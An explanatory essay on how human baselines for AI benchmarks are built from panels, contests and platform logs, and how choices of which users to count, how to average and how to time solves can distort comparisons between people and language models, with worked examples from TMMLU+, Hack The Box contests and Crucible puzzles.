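# Human baselines from platform users: how they are built, and why comparing language models with them can mislead

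## What a human baseline is and where its numbers come from

A human baseline is a figure for how well people do on an AI benchmark. Researchers compare it with the scores of AI models, and it usually appears as one row in a table or one line on a chart. For example, *TMMLU+* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports a human score of 68.2% on the benchmark of the same name, a large set of exam questions in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. The best language model in that comparison, Qwen-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 62.1%.

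If a model scores six points below human performance, a reader needs to know how the human score was produced to interpret the gap. It matters who the people were, because teenagers sitting a school exam and pharmacists sitting a licensing exam would give different figures. The reader also needs to know which tasks the people did, whether the model did the same ones, how many tries and what help each had, and which average combined the answers into a single score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers for much of this: how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited and paid them, the uncertainty around the result, and any important difference between the human test and the AI test.

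### Basic terms

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some wider ability. In its example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A score is the metric's result for one contestant, human or machine, and is usually the percentage of problems the contestant got right.

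Many human scores come from platform users, who are people with accounts on a site that hosts the tasks. They choose what to try and when to stop, so their engagement, or how much effort they put in, varies enormously, from opening one task to working through the whole set. The completion rate of a task is the number of users who solved it divided by the number counted as having tried it. Somebody has to decide which users count as having tried the task, and that decision can change the rate a lot.

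A first run is a person's or model's first attempt at a task it has not seen before. Verifying a first run mostly takes good record-keeping for a person, but it is harder for a model because its training text may have included the question and its answer.

### Why a raw score needs a comparison

Suppose the row had read only "Qwen-72B 62.1%". TMMLU+ questions have four options, so random guessing yields about 25%. *Measuring Taiwanese Mandarin Language Understanding* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a rival benchmark, reports that some TMMLU+ questions depend on images or tables missing from the dataset, so even a perfect test-taker could not count on 100%. Knowing these limits would not be enough to tell whether 62.1% is a good result.

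An outside reference point makes a raw score easier to interpret, but the choice of reference point affects how good the score looks. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *KMMLU*, tested models on Korean exam questions and found that recent ones struggled to get past 60%. They compared this with the exams' pass mark of 80%, which made the models look like clear failures. On TMMLU+, a similar score falls just short of the average test-taker's. The exams differ, so the two scores are not equal achievements, but a model can still be far below the mark examiners require and close to the average candidate's score.

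*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, gives one reason to compare models with people. It treats human capability as a key reference point because a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities would be a historic milestone and would open up many applications. It proposes to place a model along the whole distribution of human scores, by the percentage of people the model outperforms, rather than comparing it only with the average.

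A mean alone does not show what share of test-takers a model beat. If the scores of the TMMLU+ test-takers had followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a model at 62.1% would have beaten about 2% of them. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 15 points, it would have beaten about a third.

### How common human baselines are

Most benchmark papers have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmark papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For each paper, a reviewer answered "Does the paper present a human baseline on the task?" The published tally is 146 yes and 305 no.

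Those two numbers add up to 451, six more than the number of papers, and the review contains no explanation for the difference. The share it gives, 32.4%, is 146 out of 451. With 445 as the base it would be 32.8%, so the discrepancy hardly matters. The coding is a larger source of doubt, because two reviewers who independently coded a random sample of papers agreed on this question only about 80% of the time. The evidence supports "roughly a third", but not a figure with a decimal place. A "yes" can also mean anything from a panel of hundreds to a pair of colleagues.

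The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a longer task, *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes human baselines without AI as rare, probably because the tasks take people so long. A person can answer a multiple-choice question in a minute but may need an afternoon to build working software.

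### Panels, contests and logs

The human numbers usually come from people the researchers hire, the results of a live contest, or the activity logs of a platform.

A recruited panel consists of people hired to try the tasks under set conditions. It is the most expensive source. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, or about three hours each, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with around five years' experience on average. These attempts covered 148 of the 169 tasks, and the researchers estimated the human time for the other 21 themselves. The professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the shortest tasks, but in only 286 of 558 on the longer ones.

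Researchers who pay participants can decide who takes part, what instructions and tools they get, and how long they have. Burnell and colleagues want people to work under the same conditions as the model, and they recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On the same programming task, METR's professionals would produce a very different human baseline from that sample. Both choices are defensible, because specialists help test whether a model can do a specialist's job, while a cross-section of adults helps show how its abilities compare with people's in general. Hired panels also supply human scores for the ARC-AGI puzzle tests.

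Panels can be very small. In *AppSci-Bench*, where the task is to build an AI agent for a business, only two people attempted each task, so one unusually good or bad attempt can change the human baseline a great deal. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.8. This is realistic, since few developers today would work without such a tool, but it means the baseline measures a person working with a model, not a person alone. *AppSci-Bench* also compared each human attempt with the mean of three successful builds by the AI system, so failed builds could not lower the AI score.

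Researchers can take human results from a live contest that somebody else has already paid for. Organisers give every entrant the same tasks and deadline, and a prize or a place in the ranking gives people a reason to work hard. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning agents, takes its human comparison from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. The ranking shows how the whole field of contestants performed, not only their average. But the researchers do not choose the contestants or the rules. People enter contests they think they have some chance in, often in teams and with their own tools. Winners may publish their solutions, and later models can be trained on them. Researchers also cannot easily give the same contestants a new task.

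Platform logs are the easiest source to collect because the site already records who opened a task, what they submitted and when. A single export may cover thousands of people. But researchers have almost no control over how users work. Users pick the tasks they like, look things up, come back a week later or give up after thirty seconds.

Low engagement can lower a human baseline considerably, as one comparison shows, although it used forum posts and not solve records. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer health questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, found that the physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Some of the physicians' replies were a single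 curt line. The 22% therefore measures the quality of what doctors will type for a stranger on a forum, which is a poor guide to what they know. Collins still defends the comparison, because people who debate whether AI should replace human judgement tend to imagine an ideal physician, while a benchmark uses the ones who actually answered. This is a good defence if the question is which reply would serve the person on the forum better, but not if it is who knows more medicine.

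### The human score in TMMLU+

The human score for TMMLU+ is a simple example of one computed from records of answers. The benchmark has 22,690 questions in 66 subjects, most of them from public exams held between 1998 and 2023. Tam and colleagues had human answers for 44 of the subjects. For each question, they divided the number of correct responses by the total number of responses. The benchmark's overall score is averaged within each subject, then within each of four categories, and then across the categories.

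| Category | Humans (%) | Qwen-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Social sciences | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| Humanities | 69.5 | 52.1 |
| Other | 68.5 | 60.6 |
| Published average | 68.2 | 62.1 |

The model's four category scores average 61.6, not 62.1. Much of the human lead comes from the humanities, which in this benchmark means mostly law, tax and trust practice. That category has about 9% of the full benchmark's test questions but a quarter of the weight in the average. Weighting the categories by number of test questions would cut the human lead from 6.6 points to about 5.5. This estimate is rough because the weights come from all 66 subjects, while the human data cover 44.

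The choice of prompt matters about as much. The 62.1% is a zero-shot score, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. With five examples, GPT-4 reached 67.5% on all 66 subjects, less than a point below the human figure for the 44 subjects.

Tam and colleagues also found that Qwen-72B beat people in every major category on hard questions, defined as those that at most 25% of human responses got right. With four options, random guessing would also be expected to match or beat people on these questions, so the result is weaker evidence of the model's strength than it appears.

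It is also unclear whether the model was seeing the questions for the first time. Chen and colleagues found most of the TMMLU+ questions on one website, yamol.tw, and found text from that site in mC4, a corpus that many developers use for training. Tam and colleagues had tested statistically for leaked questions and flagged only 0.48% of them, but they ran the test on Qwen-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one that scored highest in their table.

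Even less is known about the people who answered. Tam and colleagues call them test-takers but don't say who they were, how many answered each question or whether anyone answered twice. The yamol site is for exam practice, and according to the App Store listing for its app, *阿摩線上測驗*, the app has modes for sitting full papers, drawing questions at random and repeating questions the user got wrong. No one has stated in print that the human answers came from there. If they came from any site of that kind, the way repeat attempts were counted would affect the baseline. Suppose 100 users answer a question and 50 get it right, then the other 50 try again later and 40 of them succeed. The first-run rate is 50%. The share of correct responses, which is the TMMLU+ measure, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. The completion rate, which is the share of users who eventually got the question right, is 90%.

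## Deciding which users to count

A contest leaderboard shows a model's rank. To work out what share of the contestants the model beat, a researcher has to divide that rank by the number of contestants. A platform can usually supply several counts, because many people who register never open a task, and many who open one never solve anything. A stricter definition of a contestant leaves a smaller group, which makes the same rank look worse.

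Security contests are useful examples because their organisers often publish more than one count of participants. Most of those below are capture-the-flag contests, in which each task hides a short piece of text called the flag. A team scores by finding and submitting it, so the platform can mark every answer automatically.

### One rank, several percentiles

In March 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two contests on Hack The Box, a commercial cybersecurity training platform. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report the results of both in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

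The AI vs. Humans contest lasted 48 hours and had 20 tasks that AI teams could do on their own computers. The best AI entrant, an agent called CAI, solved 19 of them and came 20th. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one task.

Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest, had 62 tasks and many more teams. CAI solved 20 tasks and came 859th, in the top 11% of the 8,129 registered teams and the top 22% of the 3,994 that solved at least one task. The table also includes two of Palisade's own agents and an entry by Anthropic's model Claude in picoCTF, a contest for high-school students.

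| Entrant and contest | Tasks solved | Rank | Among registered teams | Among teams with at least one solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI, AI vs. Humans | 19 of 20 | 20 | top 5% | top 13% |
| CAI, Cyber Apocalypse | 20 of 62 | 859 | top 11% | top 22% |
| Palisade Claude Code, Cyber Apocalypse | 5 of 62 | 2,496 | top 31% | top 62% |
| Palisade React&Plan, Cyber Apocalypse | 2 of 62 | 3,199 | top 39% | top 80% |
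| Claude, picoCTF 2025 | 32 of 41 | 297 | top 3% | top 5% |

Petrov and Volkov report CAI's Cyber Apocalypse result as top 10% and top 21%. Both figures slightly overstate the result. For example, a team had to rank 812th or better to be in the top 10% of 8,129 teams.

Which teams are counted matters most for the weaker agents. React&Plan solved two of 62 tasks but finished ahead of about 60% of registered teams. More than half of those teams solved nothing, so a single solve was enough to beat the median team. Among teams with at least one solve, React&Plan was just above the bottom fifth.

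A very strict threshold lowers CAI's relative standing further. In AI vs. Humans, 33 teams solved at least 19 of the 20 tasks, and CAI's 20th place puts it in the top 61% of that group. The 19 teams above it solved all 20, so 20th was the best rank a team that missed a task could get. CAI was therefore in the top 5%, the top 13% or the lower half, depending on which teams are counted.

The largest count tends to get repeated. The contest had 403 registered teams, including the AI teams, but Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), the company's own account, describes AI teams competing against 403 human teams. The same article later puts the number of active human teams at 150. Eight months later, SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) repeated the larger number as "403 human red teams". The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gave both percentiles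 for Cyber Apocalypse but called the smaller group "active teams". That group excludes all the teams that tried and failed, but a reader could easily assume it includes them.

A percentile of teams is also different from a percentile of people. The 8,129 teams in Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players, or a little over two each. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) places its agent in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 "participating teams" at picoCTF 2024, but its introduction describes these teams as 7,000 "human participants".

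### Who enters the contest

A threshold can only select from the people who entered, and different contests attract very different people. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests during 2025 and listed the results in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025). Claude did best in picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. It came 39th of about 180 teams in an invitation-only contest for technology companies. In a qualifying round for college teams that defend a network against live attackers, it came 10th of 28, and in the regional round that followed, it came 6th of 9. It solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON, two of the hardest contests.

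Anthropic describes Claude as "often placing in the top 25%", which it did in three of the seven entries. Claude's placing mostly got worse as the field got stronger, but the tasks also got harder, so it is unclear from these results how much each contributed.

Claude's third result in the top 25% came from AI vs. Humans, where it finished 30th. Anthropic divides by 161 teams, which puts Claude in the top 19%. Dividing by the 403 registered teams would have put it in the top 7%. Claude also started 32 minutes late because the researcher in charge was moving into a new apartment. Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time.

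Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF, and neither did about 70% of the teams. If every entrant counts, Claude tied with most of the field. Requiring at least one solve would leave only teams that beat Claude, but the same rule would also exclude Claude from the comparison.

### NeuroGrid and the shrinking lead

Hack The Box ran a larger comparison, NeuroGrid, over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Its March 2026 report, *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, gives the number of teams at three stages. Among teams that solved at least one task, AI teams solved an average of 27% of the tasks and human-only teams solved 16%. The averages for the two wider groups can be calculated from these figures, because the additional teams in those groups solved nothing.

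| Teams counted | Human-only teams | AI teams | Average solve rate, human-only | Average solve rate, AI | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 1,337 | 156 | 5% | 15% | 2.9 times |
| Attempted at least one task | 958 | 120 | 7% | 20% | 2.7 times |
| Solved at least one task | 441 | 87 | 16% | 27% | 1.7 times |

Hack The Box's headline figure for teams that attempted something is higher, at 3.2 times, because the company averages differently. It divides the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each task, then takes the mean of the 36 ratios. The company says it does this to stop the most popular tasks from dominating the result, but the method also gives a lot of weight to tasks that hardly any human team solved. Suppose AI teams solve one task 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, while human teams solve them 40% and 1% of the time. The two ratios are 1.5 and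 5, with a mean of 3.25, although the AI teams' average solve rate is only about 1.6 times the human one.

The lead shrinks when only higher-ranked teams are counted. It is 3.2 times across all teams that attempted a task, 2.84 times among the top 25%, 2.3 times among the top 10% and 1.69 times among the top 5%.

Part of the fall comes from teams that gave up or solved nothing. Of the human teams that attempted at least one task, 54% solved none, compared with about 28% of the AI teams. Excluding lower-ranked teams therefore removes more zeros from the human average than from the AI average. The ratio of AI to human solve rates also has a lower maximum when the human rate is high. If people solve a task half the time, an AI team can do at most twice as well. The best human team solved all 36 tasks, and the best AI team solved 32.

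Hack The Box treats the same figures as career stages, labeling the result for all teams "Early Career", the top 25% "Mid Career" and the top 5% "Elite", and it advises employers accordingly. The ranking doesn't justify these labels, because a low rank can reflect low engagement as easily as low skill. An experienced professional who solved one task in a lunch break would rank below a student who worked all weekend. The top 5% may also be a very small group, with 48 human teams and six AI teams if the company took the percentiles separately for each side.

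Unlike the AI teams' advantage in solve rates, their advantage in speed grows when only the top teams are counted. Among teams that solved a task, AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast as human teams across the whole field, but 4.1 times as fast among the top 5%. A company that wanted to make AI look strong could quote the whole field for solve rates and the top 5% for speed, and the first page of the report quotes both.

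People oversaw the AI teams throughout, so the contest compared people using AI with people who were supposed to work without it. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes supervising the AI entrant that came fifth by launching its agents, noticing when they stopped, and prompting them to try something new when they gave up. 0ca worked more interactively with the model on five of the tasks, limited spending, and tried one of the most effective set-ups only on the last day. Effort and budget evidently varied among the AI entrants as well as the human ones. Organisers also cannot be sure that a human-only team has used no AI, and for a contest in 2026 Hack The Box reserved the right to review teams for signs of automated solving.

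Hack The Box has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Capture the Flag* page markets ready-made contests to employers, and in December 2025 it launched a product for testing AI agents beside human staff. A business that trains people and tests AI benefits from a finding that AI helps a great deal but still needs skilled people. The counts are more complete than most organisers publish, and this interest is no reason to reject them, but the summaries need checking. The report gives the share of AI teams that solved at least one task as 73.3%, although 87 out of 120 is 72.5%. More seriously, the company's press release attributes the 16% solve rate to "top human-only teams", when it is the average for all human teams that solved at least one task.

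### The case for and against each threshold

Registered users are the easiest to count. People register before they see the tasks, so the count doesn't depend on how hard the tasks are, and people who fail are still included. But so are people who never took part. A percentile among registered teams therefore partly measures attendance, which favors a model because it always takes part when someone runs it.

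Opening a task is better evidence that a user took part. Hack The Box measures solve times from when a team downloads a task's files or starts its server, so it already logs this. Counting everyone who opened a task includes people who worked for hours and failed, whom a human baseline needs, but it also includes people who glanced at the task and left. A researcher can exclude those who left quickly by setting a minimum time, but some of them left because they could see the task was beyond them, and removing them makes the remaining users look more able than the full group.

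Counting only users who attempted a task is a possible middle ground, but it requires a definition of an attempt, which the NeuroGrid report does not give. If an attempt means submitting an answer, the rule's effect depends on the kind of task. Almost everyone who reads a multiple-choice question can pick an option, so a quiz site would count most of the users who fail. In a capture-the-flag contest, people usually know that they haven't found the flag, so many who fail will never submit anything and would not be counted.

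The number of teams that attempted a task can still be informative where organisers publish it. In NeuroGrid, 72% of registered human teams did so. Petrov and Volkov give no such count for Cyber Apocalypse, but if the share was the same there, about 5,800 teams attempted a task and CAI was in roughly the top 15% of them.

Requiring at least one solve removes the no-shows and guarantees that a team had a working set-up, and a researcher can often apply the rule from a public leaderboard without access to logs. But the rule selects on the outcome being measured, because it discards people for failing, so it can only raise the human average. On a benchmark with a single task, the human score would be 100% by definition. In NeuroGrid, the average more than doubles, from 7% to 16%.

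Counting only teams with at least one solve excludes more teams as the tasks get harder. About 62% of registered teams solved something in picoCTF 2025, 49% in Cyber Apocalypse and 39% in AI vs. Humans, while only about 30% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF did. "The top 20% of teams with at least one solve" is therefore a different standard in each contest. A researcher who makes a benchmark harder will also get a more skilled human comparison group, without choosing to. The bias is small when a contest has many tasks and some are very easy, since almost anyone who tries will solve something.

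If a baseline counts only users who finished most of the tasks, "finished" can mean either tried or solved. Users who tried nearly every task are a good match for a model, which normally has to attempt the whole benchmark, because their scores then cover the same tasks. But there are few such users, and people who are doing badly tend to leave early. Users who solved most of the tasks form an elite baseline. This is reasonable for testing whether models can match the best people, provided the baseline is clearly labeled as elite.

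Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) uses about the most elite baseline possible. It compares 16 models with only the record solutions to TIS-100, a programming puzzle game whose players have spent a decade improving their solutions on a public leaderboard. The benchmark judges each program by its speed and size. On 18 of 55 puzzles, the models found 133 new programs that improved on the best known trade-offs between the two, including three outright speed records. Within days, players had taken up these programs and improved on most of them. Because the baseline includes only record solutions, the results don't show how models compare with an ordinary player, who may never have finished the game.

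### When all the users are regulars

No threshold can correct for the absence of people who never visited the site. Connections, a daily word puzzle from the *New York Times*, asks players to sort 16 words into four groups of four. lechmazur's *nyt-connections*, a benchmark built on the puzzle, takes a human baseline from the newspaper's player statistics for December 2024 to February 2025, which a Reddit user had compiled. The average player solved about 71% of the puzzles, and the daily solve rate ranged from 39% on the hardest day to 98% on the easiest.

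lechmazur points out that these players are self-selected and probably better at the puzzle than the general population. Many of them presumably play every morning. The 71% is a fair figure for Connections players, but it probably overstates how well a randomly chosen adult would do. An earlier study, *Connecting the Dots* (2024), separated novice from expert players. Both groups beat the best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fully solved 18% of the games, but only the experts did so by a wide margin.

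The benchmark also has an elite line, at 100%, for players who won every game in the three months. Someone who wins 97% of the time has about a 6% chance of winning 90 games in a row, so a very large group of such players will include many who have perfect records but are no better than the rest. Choosing players for their perfect records and then reporting their score as 100% is another case of selecting on the outcome.

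Models passed the average player some time ago. When lechmazur had them play under the same rules as people, with feedback and up to four mistakes, OpenAI's o1 won 98.9% of its games, which would be one loss in 90. DeepSeek R1 came closest to the average player. Both models date from the winter of 2024–25, so the average player's 71% win rate has been too low to test leading models since then. Even the elite players' win rate was only about one point above o1's. lechmazur suggested counting mistakes instead of wins to separate the best players from the best models.

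The main leaderboard uses a harder version of the puzzles, with extra trick words and a single attempt. In April 2025, o1 scored 70.8% on it. No human player had faced those puzzles, so the similarity to the human score of 71% doesn't show that o1 matched human players.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A researcher who has already seen the model's rank can choose a threshold that makes the result more striking, perhaps without meaning to. It is safer to write down the rule before looking at any model scores, and to base it on the research question. If the question is how a model compares with people who make a real effort, the rule should measure effort, such as opening at least five tasks or spending at least an hour on the site. If the question is whether the model matches experts, the researcher should identify experts by something outside the benchmark, such as their results in earlier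 contests. In either case, the rule should not depend on success at the benchmark tasks if the logs contain enough information to avoid it. The same applies to percentiles from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, because they depend just as much on which accounts are counted.

Sometimes the only source is a public leaderboard, and the best available count is the number of teams with at least one solve. The researcher can still report a second percentile from a wider group, along with the number of users in each group. A wide gap between the two percentiles shows that the result depends heavily on users who did little or nothing. For CAI in Cyber Apocalypse, one line would be enough: 20 of 62 tasks solved, rank 859, top 11% of 8,129 registered teams, top 22% of the 3,994 teams that solved at least one task.

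## Turning activity logs into completion rates and solve times

After deciding whom to count, researchers turn the log of submissions into figures for each task, usually a completion rate and a time to solve. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a set of security puzzles, alongside AI models' times on the same puzzles. Its 70 puzzles come from Crucible, a platform run by the security company Dreadnode, where visitors probe AI systems for weaknesses and receive a hidden flag when they succeed. The paper gives human figures for 27 of the 70 puzzles, and five of those 27 show the range.

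| Puzzle | Users | Solves | Completion rate | Mean human time (hours) | Model times, fastest to slowest (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| puppeteer2 | 83 | 76 | 92% | 7.3 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| bear4 | 180 | 148 | 82% | 41.6 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| whatistheflag4 | 73 | 41 | 56% | 11.5 | 1.6 to 19.9 |
| turtle | 69 | 4 | 6% | 1,296.5 | 0.3 to 18.4 |
| brig1 | 90 | 5 | 6% | 2,439.9 | no model solved it |

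In the bear4 row, most people who tried the puzzle solved it, which suggests that it is easy, yet they took nearly two days on average. OpenAI's o3-mini took 0.4 minutes, so it appears to be about 6,200 times as fast as a person.

### What the columns measure

Dawson and colleagues do not say who counts as a "user" of a puzzle, when timing started for human solvers, or which months the logs cover.

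*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same team, fills some of the gaps. It analyses 214,271 submissions that 1,674 people made to 30 Crucible puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025. It measures time to solve from a user's first submission to the successful one, including any breaks. The paper does not define a user of a puzzle either, but the definition can be inferred from its figures. The user counts for the 30 puzzles add up to 6,627, or 3.96 per person, which matches the average number of puzzles that users "attempted". A user of a puzzle is therefore someone who submitted at least one attempt at it, so the count leaves out people who only read the description.

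The AIRTBench table may follow the same rules, but it cannot be a later count of the same records, because the number of users in a cumulative log should not fall. The earlier paper, from April 2025, lists 492 users for bear4, while AIRTBench, from June, lists 180. For whatistheflag4, the number of users falls from 200 to 73 and the mean time from 288.3 hours to 11.5. A filter, a shorter period or a stricter definition of a user could each explain the drop, but Dawson and colleagues mention none of them.

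The puzzles also changed while the log was running. On 25 March 2025 Dreadnode replaced the AI system that users attack in nine of the 27 puzzles, including puppeteer2 and brig1. All the human attempts in the April paper came before that date. At least one of the AI contestants, a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came after it. If the human records in AIRTBench are mostly as old as those in the April paper, people and models were attacking different targets under the same puzzle name. (The target in bear4 stayed the same.)

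### Staying and succeeding

A completion rate combines two things that a log can separate:

completion rate = share of users who make a serious try × share of those who solve the task

Suppose half the people who submit an answer to a puzzle then quit immediately, and 70% of the rest solve it. The completion rate is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. A harder puzzle would have the same rate if everyone worked on it for an hour and 35% solved it. Dawson and colleagues set the models to continue until they found the flag or used up 100 steps, so the 70% is the closer human comparison, although leaving out the early quitters somewhat overstates human ability.

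For many of these puzzles on Crucible, a person counts as a user after typing a single message, so there could be many casual users. The median user made 18 submissions in total and attempted two puzzles. Neither paper splits the completion rates by effort, although the logs would allow it.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) gives enough detail about a real contest to separate those who tried a task from those who didn't, though the only sign of trying is that a team launched the task. Hack The Box and HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, held the 11-task contest over ten days in September 2025. Of 504 registrants, 217 solved at least one task. Of those 217, 170 launched the final task and 74 solved it.

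Of the registered teams, 43% solved at least one task, 78% of those launched the final task, and 44% of those that launched it solved it. The final task's completion rate is therefore 15% among registered teams, 34% among teams with at least one solve, and 44% among those that also launched it. The 44% averages two very different groups. All 124 teams with ten or more solves launched the final task, and 73 of them (59%) solved it. Of the 93 teams with one to nine solves, 46 launched it and one solved it. Solving the final task counts toward a team's total, but only one team reached ten solves that way, and excluding that team leaves the rate at 59%.

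### Losing users along a series

The loss of users is easiest to see in a series of linked puzzles, such as Crucible's whatistheflag, which has six numbered parts. The last column below is a new calculation from the AIRTBench counts.

| Part | Users | Solves | Completion rate | Solves as a share of part 1 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 132 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 121 | 81 | 67% | 43% |
| 3 | 94 | 41 | 44% | 22% |
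| 4 | 73 | 41 | 56% | 22% |
| 5 | 59 | 28 | 47% | 15% |
| 6 | 51 | 25 | 49% | 13% |

The completion rate stays close to half from part 3 onward, although Mulla and colleagues describe the series as increasingly complex. The last four parts may still differ in difficulty, because each rate covers only the users who tried that part, and their number keeps falling. The published rate for part 6 is 49% of just 51 users. If those 51 were all among the 187 who tried part 1, then 13% of the people who started the series solved the last part.

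This calculation assumes that the later users are a subset of the first ones. Readers can't check this from the table because it doesn't identify users. Only 41 people solved part 3 but 73 tried part 4, so Crucible evidently let at least 32 people try part 4 without solving part 3. Somebody could even have started with part 6. In that case the 13% would mix two populations, and the true share of starters who finished would be lower. Anyone with the raw log could check.

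If that assumption holds, the two figures give a rough range for how the original 187 would have done on part 6. The 13% is right if everyone who dropped out would have failed, and the 49% is right if the dropouts were as able as those who stayed. The true rate is probably somewhere between, since some people leave because they are stuck and others because they are bored. The larger counts in the April paper show the same pattern. Between parts 1 and 6, the number of users falls from 394 to 122 and the completion rate falls from 73% to 45%. The 55 people who solved part 6 are 14% of those who tried part 1.

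### When a few users supply most of the log

A log has many more rows than people, and the rows are spread very unevenly across users and puzzles. Crucible users made 128 submissions on average, but the median was 18, so the less active half made at most about 7% of all submissions. The most active user made 37,698, or 18% of the total. One puzzle, brig1, received a quarter of all submissions.

The success rate therefore depends heavily on the unit. In the April data:

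- 2% of submissions succeeded;
- 49% of user-and-puzzle pairs ended in a solve;
- 59% of users solved at least one puzzle.

All three rates are correct. The 2% mostly reflects how little effort it takes to send another message, and that a script can send thousands, so it would make people look much worse at the puzzles than they are. The person-puzzle pair is the sensible unit for a human baseline because it counts one outcome per person per puzzle, though it still gives more weight to people who try many puzzles.

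On a game site, the same skew can make people look better than they are. *Self-directed gameplay reveals common and divergent patterns in human problem-solving* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues) describes mitpuzzles.com, a public site with logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper. The dataset has 85,919 games by 2,258 users, a mean of 38 games each. The abstract gives no median, and the mean alone doesn't show how concentrated the play was. If 100 enthusiasts had played 600 games each, they would have played 70% of the games, and everyone else would have played 12 on average. If the ratio of median to mean were the same as for Crucible submissions, the median user would have played about five games. That is only a guess, because a game takes far more effort than a message.

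Cheyette and colleagues also find that players search more efficiently with experience. A rate pooled over all games would therefore mostly describe practised players, while a model given the puzzle for the first time has had no such practice on the site. Suppose one regular plays 900 games and wins 90% of them, and nine newcomers play ten games each and win 40%. The pooled win rate is 85%, but the average of the players' own rates is 45%. A baseline for first runs should use only each person's first game. The regulars are the most valuable people in the dataset for studying how expertise develops, which is what Cheyette and colleagues want to do.

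### Elapsed time is not working time

If AIRTBench uses the same clock as the April paper, a user who sends three messages on Monday and solves the puzzle the following Sunday has a solve time of six days. The hours in the table are hard to explain otherwise. The mean for brig1 is 2,439.9 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and it is not credible that the five people who solved it each spent that long working on it.

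A few returning users can produce such means. Suppose 146 of the 148 people who solved bear4 took 25 minutes, and the other two gave up, came back and succeeded 127 days after their first attempt. The mean would be 41.6 hours, the published figure. Nobody outside Dreadnode knows whether the real distribution looks like this, because the table gives only the mean.

Solve times also depend on when the clock starts. Bozdemir and colleagues measured the time to each team's first solve in two ways. The median was 13.6 hours from the start of the contest, but only 0.32 hours (19 minutes) from the moment the team first launched a task. The first figure is over 40 times the second because it includes the time before teams launched a task. Even when timed from first launch, 11 of the 217 teams took more than a day, which presumably included time spent asleep.

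Crucible's solve times can also be too short, because the clock starts with the first submission and leaves out the time a person spends reading the puzzle and thinking about what to send. Someone whose first message works has a solve time of zero. The models' times cover the whole run. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the models when people solve the puzzle quickly, and very unfair to anyone who took a break.

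Mulla and colleagues defend calendar time because it includes reflection away from the keyboard, which no log can record. This is reasonable, since people do solve puzzles while doing other things. But calendar time also includes long breaks such as holidays, which outweigh the time spent reflecting when solve times are averaged.

Some "human" solve times also include automated work. Crucible lets users connect through code, and Mulla and colleagues classed about 5% of user-and-puzzle pairs as partly or wholly automated. Those users took much longer in calendar time. On bear4, solvers who used automation took a mean of 430.8 hours, compared with 30.9 for those who worked by hand and 68.1 for all solvers. All 11 solves of the popcorn puzzle involved automation, so it has no purely manual time to compare with a model's. The classification is approximate, and the researchers think it probably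 labels some manual sessions as automated.

### What other measures of time would show

The simplest fix is to use a median. Mulla and colleagues report that successful users spent a median of 22 minutes. Weighting the mean times in their table by the number of solves gives an overall mean of about 97 hours, roughly 260 times as long. For whatistheflag4, the table's mean for manual solvers is 321.4 hours, about 4,900 times the 3.9 minutes that the paper's text gives for a typical manual solve.

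These medians need some caution. Besides the 22 minutes for all successful users, the paper reports medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solves and 11.6 minutes for automated ones. A combined median must lie between the medians of its two groups, so the three figures must differ in how time was measured or what was counted. Some may cover single sessions, without breaks. Still, all three are in minutes, while the means are in hours or days.

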